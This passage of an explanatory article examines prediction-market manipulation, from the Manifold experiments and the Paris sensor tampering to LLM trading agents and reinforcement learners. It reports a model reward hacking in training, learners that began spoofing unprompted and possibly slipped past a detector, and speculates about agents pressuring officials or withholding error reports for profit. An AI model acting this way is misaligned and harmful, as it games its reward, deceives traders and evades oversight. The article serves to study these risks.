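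The 2006 experiment's method is also open to some doubt. It used a design from Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder (1988), in which each trader has part of the information needed to work out an asset's value. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger replication mostly failed to reproduce Plott and Sunder's key findings, although markets with a modified design did combine the traders' information. If a market doesn't combine information well even without manipulators, it is a poor place to test whether manipulators can stop it from doing so.

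Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acted as managers who could base decisions on a market. The managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were present, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies. Someone who wants a company to ignore a forecast may therefore only need to make its managers suspect manipulation.

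### Racetracks and election markets

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed $500 and $1,000 bets on horses and cancelled them before the race. Racetrack odds depend on how the bettors' pooled money is divided among the horses, so a large bet visibly shortens a horse's odds, and cancelling it removes that direct effect. Any change that remained had to come from other bettors. Camerer compared each horse with a similar one at similar odds.

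The temporary bets drew slightly more money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer concludes that some bettors took the bets as information while others did not. But the bets stood for only about 12 minutes, and people who bet on races every week may largely agree on what the odds should be.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied two attacks on TradeSports, an online exchange, during the 2004 US presidential election. On 13 September, the price of the contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell 13 points in 14 minutes, where a point is one percentage point of probability. The effect remained detectable for about 45 minutes. On 15 October, a single investor's sales drove the price from 54 points to 10 in about three minutes. Three minutes after that attack ended, the price was statistically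 indistinguishable from its earlier level.

The October seller would have lost more than 10% by buying the contracts back immediately. The September seller might have gained up to 4%, because the price recovered more slowly. Rhode and Strumpf think even that profit is unlikely, because buying back so many contracts would have raised the price.

But if the seller wanted publicity, the October attack may have succeeded, even though the price recovered within minutes. It cost about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

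Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment in 2000 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange. The exchange had two markets that both depended on the candidates' share of the vote. In some trials the researchers traded in only one, so they could compare it with the other. Their random trades made up about 2% of total volume. Prices moved sharply at first and typically returned to their earlier level within hours. In the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly on their own candidates, prices took days to recover from alleged attempts to manipulate them.

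These studies are much better at detecting large, brief distortions than small, lasting ones. The Iowa experiment involved only 15 bets. In the TradeSports analysis, the margin of error widens with every minute after the attack, because ordinary news also moves the price. A lasting shift of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether trades have small, lasting effects on prices. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money exchange with thousands of user-created markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose, with equal probability, whether to buy YES in a market until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy NO until it fell by 5, or not trade. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

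| Time since the trade | Gap between YES and NO groups | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The researchers assigned the markets to groups at random, so there is good evidence that their trades caused the gap. Excluding the few markets that had settled by day 60, the gap was 5.9 points across the remaining 771.

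Other traders corrected the price much faster in some markets than in others. The next table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week in markets with and without certain features. "High" means at or above the median.

| Feature | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The same question was on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
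| High number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| High number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| High total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The overall pattern still makes sense, since a second source of forecasts gives traders something other than the price to rely on. Traders also have to notice a wrong price before they can correct it.

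Prices are far easier to manipulate on Manifold than on Kalshi or Polymarket. Manifold users could convert winnings into charitable donations but not into cash. The study excluded any market in which the trade would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 as a donation. The average market had 27 traders. An automated market maker sets Manifold's prices, so a price change lasts until somebody trades, whereas people who post offers in an order book can change them at any time. Part of the lasting effect may come from markets that nobody was watching.

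In a follow-up experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. The gap between the groups shrank substantially over the next six days, but prices in the YES group remained higher every day. In markets that had traded in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the gap closed. The sample was too small to establish whether real money made prices correct faster.

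The researchers weren't trying to make a profit, and a push can last without being profitable. Suppose a market like Manifold's has no fees and starts with 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO contracts in reserve, so the price is $0.50. Pushing the price to $0.55 costs $105.54 and buys 201 contracts. If nobody else trades, selling them returns exactly $105.54. If the price has slipped to $0.5375, the average correction after a week, selling them returns $103.02. The trader profits only if other people push the price above $0.55. Pushes like these would be useful mainly to someone who benefits from the changed price outside the market.

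The size of the manipulation may help explain why these results differ so much from the earlier ones. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point change leaves a price that still looks plausible, while a very large change doesn't persuade anyone. The TradeSports attacks fit this idea, because the 44-point fall disappeared much faster than the 13-point one. But two attacks are very little evidence, and the markets differed in many other ways.

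### Large traders

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the 2026 simulation study, models a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a biased view of what the contract is worth. The other bettors trade on an election, and each updates their estimate by the rule

new estimate = (1 − s) × (signal − bias) + s × old estimate

where s is the bettor's stubbornness. The signal is a noisy observation of the true state of public opinion, and ordinary bettors have no bias. With the average stubbornness of 0.3, an error in a bettor's estimate falls to less than 3% of its original size after three rounds. With a stubbornness of 0.9, 73% of it would remain.

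In the simulations, the whale moved the price only temporarily. The price moved further when the whale had more of the market's money and a less accurate valuation, and the effect lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or followed the market price. These results seem plausible, but the model makes correction easy by giving every bettor a fresh signal about the truth in every round. Many real traders check a market rarely and may have no better source than its price. The model also has no gap between bid and ask, so it can't show what moving the price would cost on a real exchange.

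A large trade can move the price without being manipulation, so the movement alone doesn't show that the trader intended to mislead anyone. The simulation study mentions a French trader whose $45 million in bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised his odds on Polymarket in 2024. Trump won and the bets paid off. The trader may have correctly judged that the price was too low, but one win doesn't prove it.

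The way a person trades is better evidence of motive. Someone who thinks a contract is too cheap wants to buy it at a low price, and has good reason to split the order and wait for new offers. But the TradeSports seller in October 2004 sold contracts for as little as 10 points minutes after they had traded at 54. A trader seeking a good price would be unlikely to do this, although a panicked or careless one might. Motive remains an inference even in well-studied cases. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined trades on the 2012 US presidential election, which Rasooly and Rozzi call only an "apparent" manipulation attempt.

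Two more recent cases involve suspicious trading for other purposes. The three Polymarket accounts that made a profit in seven minutes in December 2025 were probably moving money between themselves. Other traders are suspected of pushing bitcoin's price just before Polymarket's five-minute contracts settled, in order to change the outcome rather than other traders' opinion of it.

### How thin most markets are

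How much it costs to move the price depends on depth, the number of contracts on offer near the current price. Trading volume is easier to find and gives a rough idea of how much attention a market gets. Asterisk counted the dollars traded in several kinds of Kalshi and Polymarket markets up to March 2026. The medians for policy and news markets are from late 2025.

| Subject | Markets | Total volume | Median volume per market |
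|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, disasters and other risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Claims by political and business leaders | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |
| Policy outcomes | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 |
| Larger consequences of economic and political news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 |

A few headline markets account for much of the money. People traded $288 million on a possible US government shutdown and $145 million on whether the US would ban TikTok. Markets on US interest rates made up 85% of the volume in the last row. The $451 purchase in the earlier example would be about 3.5% of the lifetime volume of the median market in that row, a larger share than Rhode and Strumpf's trades had in the Iowa experiment, but a negligible fraction of the shutdown market's volume.

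Volume can overstate depth, because the same contracts may change hands many times, or understate it, because a single maker may post thousands that nobody buys. Order-book data show depth more directly. In the PolyBench simulation, larger stakes lowered the profitable models' returns because the bigger orders used up the best offers.

Moving the price costs more in a busy market, but the effect won't necessarily fade faster. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that it could last longer in a very large market, because traders with limited budgets would struggle to reverse it and others would be more likely to think an expensive trade came from someone with information. They didn't test this, and their results on recent trading suggest the opposite, but all their markets were far smaller than Polymarket's largest.

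### When the other traders are language models

Correction depends on traders who trust their own estimate more than the price. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this in their model with the formula

revised estimate = w × market price + (1 − w) × own estimate

where w is the weight that a trader gives to the price. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, they pushed the price from $0.50 to $0.55. When traders ignored the price as evidence (w = 0), they reversed about 40% of the push, because each had limited money and disliked risk. When traders relied on the price entirely (w = 1), they reversed none of it.

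Tao and colleagues measured something close to w for one language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model could see the market price, its forecast differed from the price by about half as much as when it couldn't, which corresponds to a w of roughly 0.5. It rarely copied the price, and when its own forecast was clearly above or below the price, it almost always stayed on that side.

Suppose someone pushes a contract from $0.41 to $0.51, and an agent's own estimate is 41%. With a w of 0.5, the agent revises its estimate to 46%. That is still below the price, but the edge on NO is now 5 cents instead of 10, which halves the Kelly bet. If the agent's software only trades on edges of more than 5 cents, the agent doesn't trade.

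The agent's memory could make this worse. Suppose it saves 46% in its notes as its own estimate and averages that with the price again in the next cycle. Its estimate rises to 48.5%, then to 49.75% a cycle later. After these three cycles, the agent would have accepted most of the false price, and the remaining edge of about 1.3 cents would be smaller than Kalshi's fee. Three cycles took between 45 minutes and two and a quarter hours in *Prediction Arena*.

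This calculation is only an illustration. Tao and colleagues' figure covers repeated forecasts on the same questions, so Gemini apparently didn't keep halving its disagreement, though it also received new search results every two days. They used real prices and didn't test how the model reacts to a sudden price jump without news. A capable model might recognize such a jump as suspicious.

Relying on the price is also often sensible. The market was more accurate than Gemini in this test, and seeing the price improved the model's forecasts. An agent that ignored prices would be harder to manipulate, but it would also bet more on its own mistakes. Developers can't easily hide the price from a model, because web pages repeat it. Tao and colleagues had to filter out 6.5% of search results to stop their models from seeing it.

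If many agents use the same model, they may all respond in the same way to an attempt to push the price. In Camerer's racetrack experiment, the net effect of large bets was close to zero partly because only some bettors took them as information. Agents that share a model might instead all trade against the push, or all treat it as partly informative.

Agents could still make thin markets harder to manipulate, because they cost little to run and can watch contracts that few people would bother with. In the Manifold experiment, distortions lasted longer in markets with no recent trading. An agent that checks such a market every hour will correct more of a distortion than a human trader who doesn't check it, even if the agent gives the current price half the weight in its estimate. But bots already did much of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, and more than half of the average distortion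 remained after two months.

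## Whether a trader can sway the event or the source that settles it

To profit from pushing up a price, a trader has to find buyers before it falls again. A trader who can change how the contract settles can profit without them, because the exchange pays $1 per winning contract at settlement.

A trader who wanted to sway the temperature contract could try to change the weather, the weather station's reading, the exchange's interpretation of the rules or, on Polymarket, the token holders' vote in a dispute. Nobody can warm a whole city for an afternoon, but in April 2026 someone may have warmed a thermometer at a Paris airport whose readings were used to settle the contracts.

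### Events that one person or a few people decide

How hard it is to change an event depends largely on how many people decide it. Suppose a trader holds 3,000 YES contracts, bought at $0.50, on a committee decision made by simple majority. The table shows the trader's average gain, before fees, from controlling one member's vote when each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way.

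| People voting | Increase in the chance of YES | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | $1,500 |
| 3 | 25 points | $750 |
| 9 | 13.7 points | $410 |
| 101 | 4.0 points | $119 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.04 points | $1.20 |

One vote is even less likely to decide the outcome if the other voters lean one way. If each of 100 other voters is 60% likely to choose YES, the chance of a tie among them is 1%, compared with 8% if each is equally likely to choose YES or NO. Chakraborty and Das treat two deciders, like Alice and Bob in their model, as close to the worst case.

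George Santos, a former US congressman, traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, the president's annual speech to Congress. The outcome depended on him alone. According to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026), the CFTC found that he made misleading public statements to affect the contracts' price. He settled the case, giving up $17,569.98 and paying a penalty of about the same size. His statements would have been unusually persuasive to other traders because only he knew his plans.

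In a second CFTC case, Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, made $107,539 between December 2025 and February 2026 on contracts about which words the president would use in speeches. The CFTC found that he had misused advance access to the texts, and Legal 500 describes no attempt to change them. But someone who could choose the words would have known at least as much as he did.

### The Paris temperature readings

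Polymarket used a single sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport to settle its contracts on Paris's daily high temperature, Euronews (2026) reports. At about 7 p.m. on 6 April 2026, the reading jumped by roughly 4°C to 22°C and then fell back. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026).

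A second spike came on 15 April. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes as the humidity dropped sharply. Both spikes set the day's official high. By that hour the high would normally have been final, so contracts on anything warmer should have been very cheap, and anyone able to raise the reading would have profited most from those. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

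Ruben Hallali, who runs a company that certifies weather insurance, noticed the first jump because he had set up alerts for sudden changes at the station. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed it too and looked for an innocent explanation, such as user error. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that they focused on the betting only after the second jump. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments.

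The readings, the payouts and the complaint are well established, and tampering is the likely explanation, but nobody has publicly shown who did it or how. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer began as speculation on Infoclimat's forum. The winnings are also uncertain. tportal's *Fen za kosu ili upaljač*, a Croatian news report, says three accounts made more than $280,000 by betting on 19°C on 15 April. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports, because a contract on exactly 19°C would have lost once the official high reached 22°C.

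Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport on 19 April but didn't cancel the bets or refund anyone, according to tportal. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the exchange in July.

Warming one unattended instrument costs almost nothing, so contracts that depend on a single reading are easy targets. If Polymarket had used the median of three stations, someone would have had to tamper with two of them. The tampering also put people who weren't trading at risk, because airports use temperature to calculate take-off distances and to decide whether planes need frost treatment.

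### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, publishes a daily map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Under the rules, as copied by the data site Struct, an intersection in the town counted as captured if any part of it appeared in red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it. A brief edit to the map was therefore enough to decide the payout.

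Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that someone shaded an intersection red on the map, the contract paid YES, and the shading was gone by the next morning. It also reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to make as much as 33,000%, which means they paid about a third of a cent per contract.

ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised, in a statement that did not mention betting. The next day it removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired. The bets give an obvious motive, but no public evidence shows that the person who changed the map held contracts or took money from someone who did.

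The time of the edit is uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the apparent capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington, but ISW dates the edit to the following night.

Traders suspect something similar happened on 29 October. Shortly before another contract settled, ISW's map showed a Russian advance on a railway in Kupiansk that two rival maps did not show. This evidence is much weaker, because maps of a front line often disagree and ISW never disowned that change. ISW objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets. It now posts a notice while its team is editing, so that readers don't treat unfinished changes as its assessment.

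### Threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, posted a short report that an Iranian missile had struck near the town of Beit Shemesh. The missile caused no injuries, but Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet turned an Israeli war reporter into a target* puts the amount bet at $14 million.

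People then began asking Fabian to change the story. At least one offered him a share of the profits, and he considered revising the report after others threatened him and his family, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In one message, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), the sender claimed they stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much on harming him. Fabian kept the report as it was, went to the police and described the threats in an article. According to NDTV (2026), Polymarket condemned the threats on 16 March and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities.

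Polymarket's response supports Fabian's account that people who bet on the contract threatened him. The only evidence for the size of their bets is their own claims, which they had reason to exaggerate. The attempt failed because one reporter refused, although he had nothing to lose by changing a few words and might have earned a great deal. A contract is safer if its rules require several independent reports, because a trader would then have to persuade or frighten several people.

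### Rulings and token votes

When a contract's wording is unclear, Kalshi decides what it means for its own contracts, and it could lose a large business if traders stopped trusting it. Polymarket's token holders debate a dispute before voting, so trying to persuade them is partly legitimate. A trader who points to a relevant sentence in the rules helps the voters, even if the trader holds 7,500 contracts, but a trader who invents a document does not.

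The proposer's $750 bond discourages false results only if other people check them. Suppose a trader holds 7,500 contracts that should pay nothing, and would lose the bond if someone successfully challenged a false proposal. Proposing the false result would be profitable on average if it had more than about a 9% chance of going unchallenged. In a busy market, it is unlikely to go unchallenged, because the traders on the other side have $7,500 at stake and two hours to dispute it.

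In March 2025, a vote wrongly settled a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders had bet about $7 million. The price of YES rose from $0.09 to $1 between 24 and 25 March, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), and the market paid YES although Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented. Malwa (2025) reports that the company accepted that the market had settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

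Many traders blamed a "UMA whale", meaning someone with enough tokens to sway the vote. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. Votes on a blockchain are public, so anyone could see that an account called BornTooLate.eth voted YES with about 1.3 million tokens. The voter's motive is harder to establish. One early report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, noted that nobody seemed to have made much money from the result. A voter who thought that news of an approaching deal was enough to settle the market as YES would have cast the same vote.

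The reports also leave unclear how much voting power one person had. Crypto Valley Journal says a single actor held 25% of UMA's voting power. CryptoRank's report on one disputed vote says holders had committed 23 million tokens, worth $25 million. If the total was similar in March 2025, BornTooLate.eth had about 6% of it, so the 25% would have to include other accounts. A holder with 25% could decide a vote alone only if less than half of the voting power took part.

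Buying a quarter of those 23 million tokens would have cost about $6.3 million, nearly as much as everyone had bet on the minerals deal, but a large holder already owns the tokens. CryptoRank reports that four holders control more than 40% of the supply, and that UMA takes only a small part of a voter's tokens as a penalty for a dishonest vote. The main cost of such a vote may be a fall in the tokens' value. If a scandal lowered their price by 5%, someone with $6.3 million of them would lose about $310,000. CryptoRank adds that most such attacks involve questions ambiguous enough for the voters to deny any dishonesty.

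### Whether automated traders were involved

The reports on these cases describe people, or accounts with unidentified owners. Santos acted in person, and only someone with permission could edit ISW's map. AI appears in the Paris case only because bettors shared an AI-generated picture of someone pointing a hair dryer at the sensor.

Software probably played a larger part in the suspicious bitcoin trades on Binance described earlier, because a new Polymarket contract settled every five minutes, but the traders remain unidentified. Trading bots were also the main victims when attackers found a way to invalidate Polymarket trades in February 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

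None of this rules out a language-model agent, because an agent's messages can look like a person's and a Polymarket account doesn't reveal what operates it. We also hear mainly about clumsy or extreme attempts, because a 5°C jump in 12 minutes or a death threat attracts attention. If an agent sent a polite email to a government office and the office published a document on Thursday instead of Monday, nobody would have any reason to investigate.

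Statistics can help detect such influence only after many attempts. Suppose an agent's messages raise an event's probability from 20% to 30%. Investigators usually don't know which contracts the agent tried to influence or what the probability would have been otherwise. Even if they knew both, they would need about 64 such contracts before the difference reached two standard errors.

### What an agent could reach with its tools

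The agents in *Prediction Arena* could only trade, search the web and keep notes, so they could affect the world only through prices. Zhang and colleagues gave them no file or command-line access and no way to transfer money to other accounts, and people monitored the runs.

Prices can influence events, but probably not much at this scale. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an argument by the news outlet The Lever that election odds shape which candidates voters, donors and journalists consider electable. The evidence for this is thin. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability examined Kalshi's odds for 645 primary elections and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than the odds implied. This suggests that the odds were wrong, but not that they changed any result. One of those underdogs, Angie Nixon, won Florida's Democratic Senate primary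 by more than ten points after Kalshi's odds had put her chance of winning at 5%.

Agents with more tools have more ways to influence an outcome. The table matches common tools with cases in which people used the same route or are suspected of using it.

| Tool | What it could affect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Email or messaging | A person who decides or reports the outcome | Messages to Fabian |
| Social-media account | Other traders, voters or token holders | Santos's public statements |
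| Permission to edit a page or database | The resolution source | ISW's map |
| Cryptocurrency exchange account | A price that settles a contract | Bitcoin trades on Binance |
| Blockchain wallet | Proposed results, disputes and token votes | Ukraine minerals vote |
| A way to hire or direct people | An event or a physical instrument | No confirmed case here |

The first two need little more than fluent writing, which language models do well. For example, anyone can invent a poll. Sempere and Lawsen describe a July 2017 poll by an unknown organisation, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a contract on her re-election fell from $0.78 to a low of $0.63 and ended the day at $0.70. A political scientist who studied the poll thought that moving the market was probably a secondary aim, after attracting attention. The contract's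 settlement did not depend on the poll, so the poll could affect only the price.

These cases show that there are ways to sway an event or the source that settles it, but not that an agent would use them. Avalon-M1, the model trained partly on simulated betting, repeatedly found ways to score without doing its tasks, so a strong reward can lead a model to methods its developers didn't intend. But it did this in training environments, where there was nobody to bribe or mislead. Developers also train models to refuse fraud and threats, which probably makes the most blatant methods less likely.

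An agent could influence outcomes without saying anything false. Suppose it monitors weather data and notices a suspicious reading that favors YES. It gains by alerting the weather service if it holds NO contracts, and by keeping quiet if it holds YES contracts. Each alert would be accurate and useful. But if many agents behaved this way, resolution sources would hear about errors mainly from traders who stood to lose from them, and the side with more money would have more agents looking for errors.

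Another concern is the number of messages agents could send. To someone with 7,500 contracts, a message with a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result is worth 75 cents, which is still more than it costs an agent to write. An agent might therefore write to every official involved, and the officials would do most of the work because they would have to read the messages.

### Which contracts are easiest to influence

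Contracts differ greatly in how many people or instruments decide them and in how easily outsiders can check the result.

| Contract | Who or what decides the payout | How easily outsiders can check | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Santos attends a speech | One person | Easily | He gave up $17,570 |
| Words in a presidential speech | The president and a few aides | Easily | Perez made $107,539 |
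| Highest temperature in Paris | One sensor | By comparing nearby stations | About $700,000 on each suspicious day |
| Capture of an intersection in Myrnohrad | One map | With difficulty | $1.3 million |
| Missile strike on a given day | News reports, including Fabian's | With difficulty in wartime | $14 million |
| Result of a team sports match | Dozens of players and officials | Easily | Sport is over 85% of Kalshi's trading |
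| National election | Millions of voters | Easily | One trader bet $45 million in 2024 |

The share for sport comes from the Congressional Research Service, as cited by HR NEWS. Most of the money on Kalshi is therefore in sports, where the result usually depends on many people acting in public. Contracts on a single player's performance are an exception, because they can depend on one person.

The ability to check a result protects traders only if someone checks it before the contract pays. Anyone could find out that Ukraine had not signed a minerals deal, and the Paris spikes were obvious to people who compared them with readings from other stations, but the payouts stood in both cases. A contract's rules usually refer to a source, not directly to the event, and many ignore later corrections. Exchanges could reduce this problem by waiting longer to pay, though honest winners would have to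 wait too.

A large market lets a trader build a position big enough to make manipulation worthwhile, but it also attracts people who will look closely at a strange result. In Paris, the unusual amount of betting helped make observers suspicious.

### Whether influence pays

Defenders of prediction markets can fairly reply that successful influence is rare, tends to leave traces and often loses people more than they gain. Asterisk counted 6,362 Kalshi and Polymarket markets in only four subject areas, and only a handful of cases are described here. The people who threatened Fabian got nothing and lost their accounts. Santos gave up what he had made and paid the same amount again. If the Myrnohrad source is right, the researcher lost a job.

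The profits are also often modest. If someone makes $20,000 by tampering with a thermometer, and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught and losing $200,000 in fines, legal fees and earnings, they only break even on average. Many people would put the cost of a criminal conviction above $200,000.

This argument is strongest for physical tampering, bribery and threats. It is weaker for a persuasive email or a well-timed post, which may be legal and which few people would notice. The known cases also understate how often influence pays, because they leave out the most successful manipulators, who haven't been caught. In Paris and in the minerals market, the exchange didn't take back the winnings even after outsiders had questioned the result.

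An agent's reward may also leave out the consequences that deter people. If a developer trains or selects agents on profit at settlement, a trade like Santos's counts as a $17,570 gain on the day it pays out. The regulator penalizes the owner later, and by then training may already have made the behavior more likely, unless the developer monitors how each agent earns its money and withholds the reward for profits like these.

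## Whether trading agents learn spoofing and collusion on their own

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In tacit collusion, traders keep their joint profits above the competitive level without an agreement or communication. A program that learns from profit could learn to do either, because its reward doesn't depend on how it made the money.

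### How cancelled orders can earn a reward

Several of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and tries some actions at random. After each action it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and ρ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less than immediate ones.

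Suppose an agent has bought 200 contracts at $0.35 and the best bid is $0.40, so selling now earns $10. In some random trials, the agent first places a large bid. Other traders take this as a sign of demand and raise their bids to $0.42. The agent's sale then earns $14, and cancelling the bid is free. If others always react this way and ρ is 0.95, the estimated value of placing the bid rises towards 0.95 × $14, or $13.30. This is more than the $10 from selling immediately, so the agent learns to place the bid first, even though the bid itself earns nothing.

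An agent can learn to place and cancel orders as a spoofer does without representing deception in its calculation. Whether this legally counts as spoofing depends on intent, but other traders lose the same amount either way. The agent learns this behavior only if other traders respond to its orders and it can cancel them before someone fills them.

### Three experiments on learned manipulation

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who moves around a small grid. Each square stands for a different portfolio of two futures contracts, and a blocked square represents a trade nobody will accept. The trader can buy, sell or wait honestly, or choose ready-made "manipulative" moves that shift the block. Most moves lose the trader one point, and reaching the target portfolio gains one.

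Manipulative moves were among the best choices in most squares. From one square, they reached the target in two moves instead of four. Raising the penalty for them to about 4.5 points made honest trading the best choice everywhere. Lowering their success rate to 50% or 10% did not. The computer worked out the best plan from complete knowledge of the rules, and the researchers had picked a grid on which manipulation could be optimal. The model therefore shows that a profit-maximiser will manipulate if that increases its profit, but not whether a learner would discover how.

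*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes a program that could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing every ten ticks of a simulated stock market. None of these moves was manipulative in itself. A genetic algorithm started with 10,000 random sequences of 800 actions, kept the most profitable, and recombined and altered them for 1,500 generations. In the winning sequence, the program bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders kept buying, and the program sold to them at higher prices.

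The program could not spoof, because it had no standing orders to cancel. It learned to push the price up and sell, but only when its trades affected prices. When Mizuta repeated the search with fixed prices, the program bought while the stock was cheap.

The market made this easy because the other 900 traders gave recent price trends, on average, 100 times as much weight as the stock's fundamental value. They also used the same random numbers in every simulation, so the algorithm could fit one sequence of trades to their predictable behavior. Mizuta ran the search only once and presents it as evidence that such learning is possible, not that it is likely. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) also finds that a learner can discover trades that profit from their own effect on the price, though it uses a simple model of price impact.

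The strongest evidence on spoofing comes from Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). His simulated stock market had about 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted short-term price changes from the order book. A Q-learning agent earned the realised profit on each sale, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, using examples from a spoofing program he had written.

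| Agent | Detector's average score (0 to 1) | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily result of each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner that could also post and cancel orders | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
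| Same learner, smaller reward for suspicious sequences | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Same learner, suspicious actions less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

In Byrd's simulation, a learning agent that could post and cancel orders began spoofing after ten simulated days of training, without being told to. It also suffered rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when another trader filled the orders it had placed to mislead. When the agent could not cancel orders, it learned to make a modest profit without spoofing.

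Byrd's two remedies both use the detector. One multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's score, so a sale that follows a suspicious sequence brings little reward. The other makes the agent less likely to pick an action that would make its recent history look like spoofing. Byrd concludes that agents trained in these ways stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The last column gives some reason to doubt this. The order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to the corrected agents as to the learner that couldn't cancel. Some of that loss may come from legitimate standing offers, but the corrected agents may also have found misleading sequences that the detector didn't recognize. The detector was trained on only one style of spoofing, and Byrd acknowledges that his method can only discourage behavior that the detector recognizes.

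### Why two traders might both hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied collusion in a repeated version of Albert Kyle's market, in which a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of informed and random orders. Their version has several informed traders instead of one, and each round they trade a new asset that then expires and pays its value.

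For example, suppose two informed traders know that an asset is worth 12 cents more than usual, and every 100 units bought raise the price by 1 cent. The table shows their expected profits.

| Trader A's order | Trader B's order | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 8 cents | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 300 | 300 | 6 cents | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 450 | 300 | 7.5 cents | $20.25 | $13.50 |

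When the two traders compete, each orders 400, because neither can then gain by changing their order alone. If both order only 300, they buy at a lower price and earn more, but each could earn still more by ordering 450 while the other stays at 300. Collusion between informed traders also makes the price a worse forecast, because it rises by only 6 of the 12 cents instead of 8.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the average profit lies between these two benchmarks:

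Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If each trader earned $17 in the example, Δ would be 0.5.

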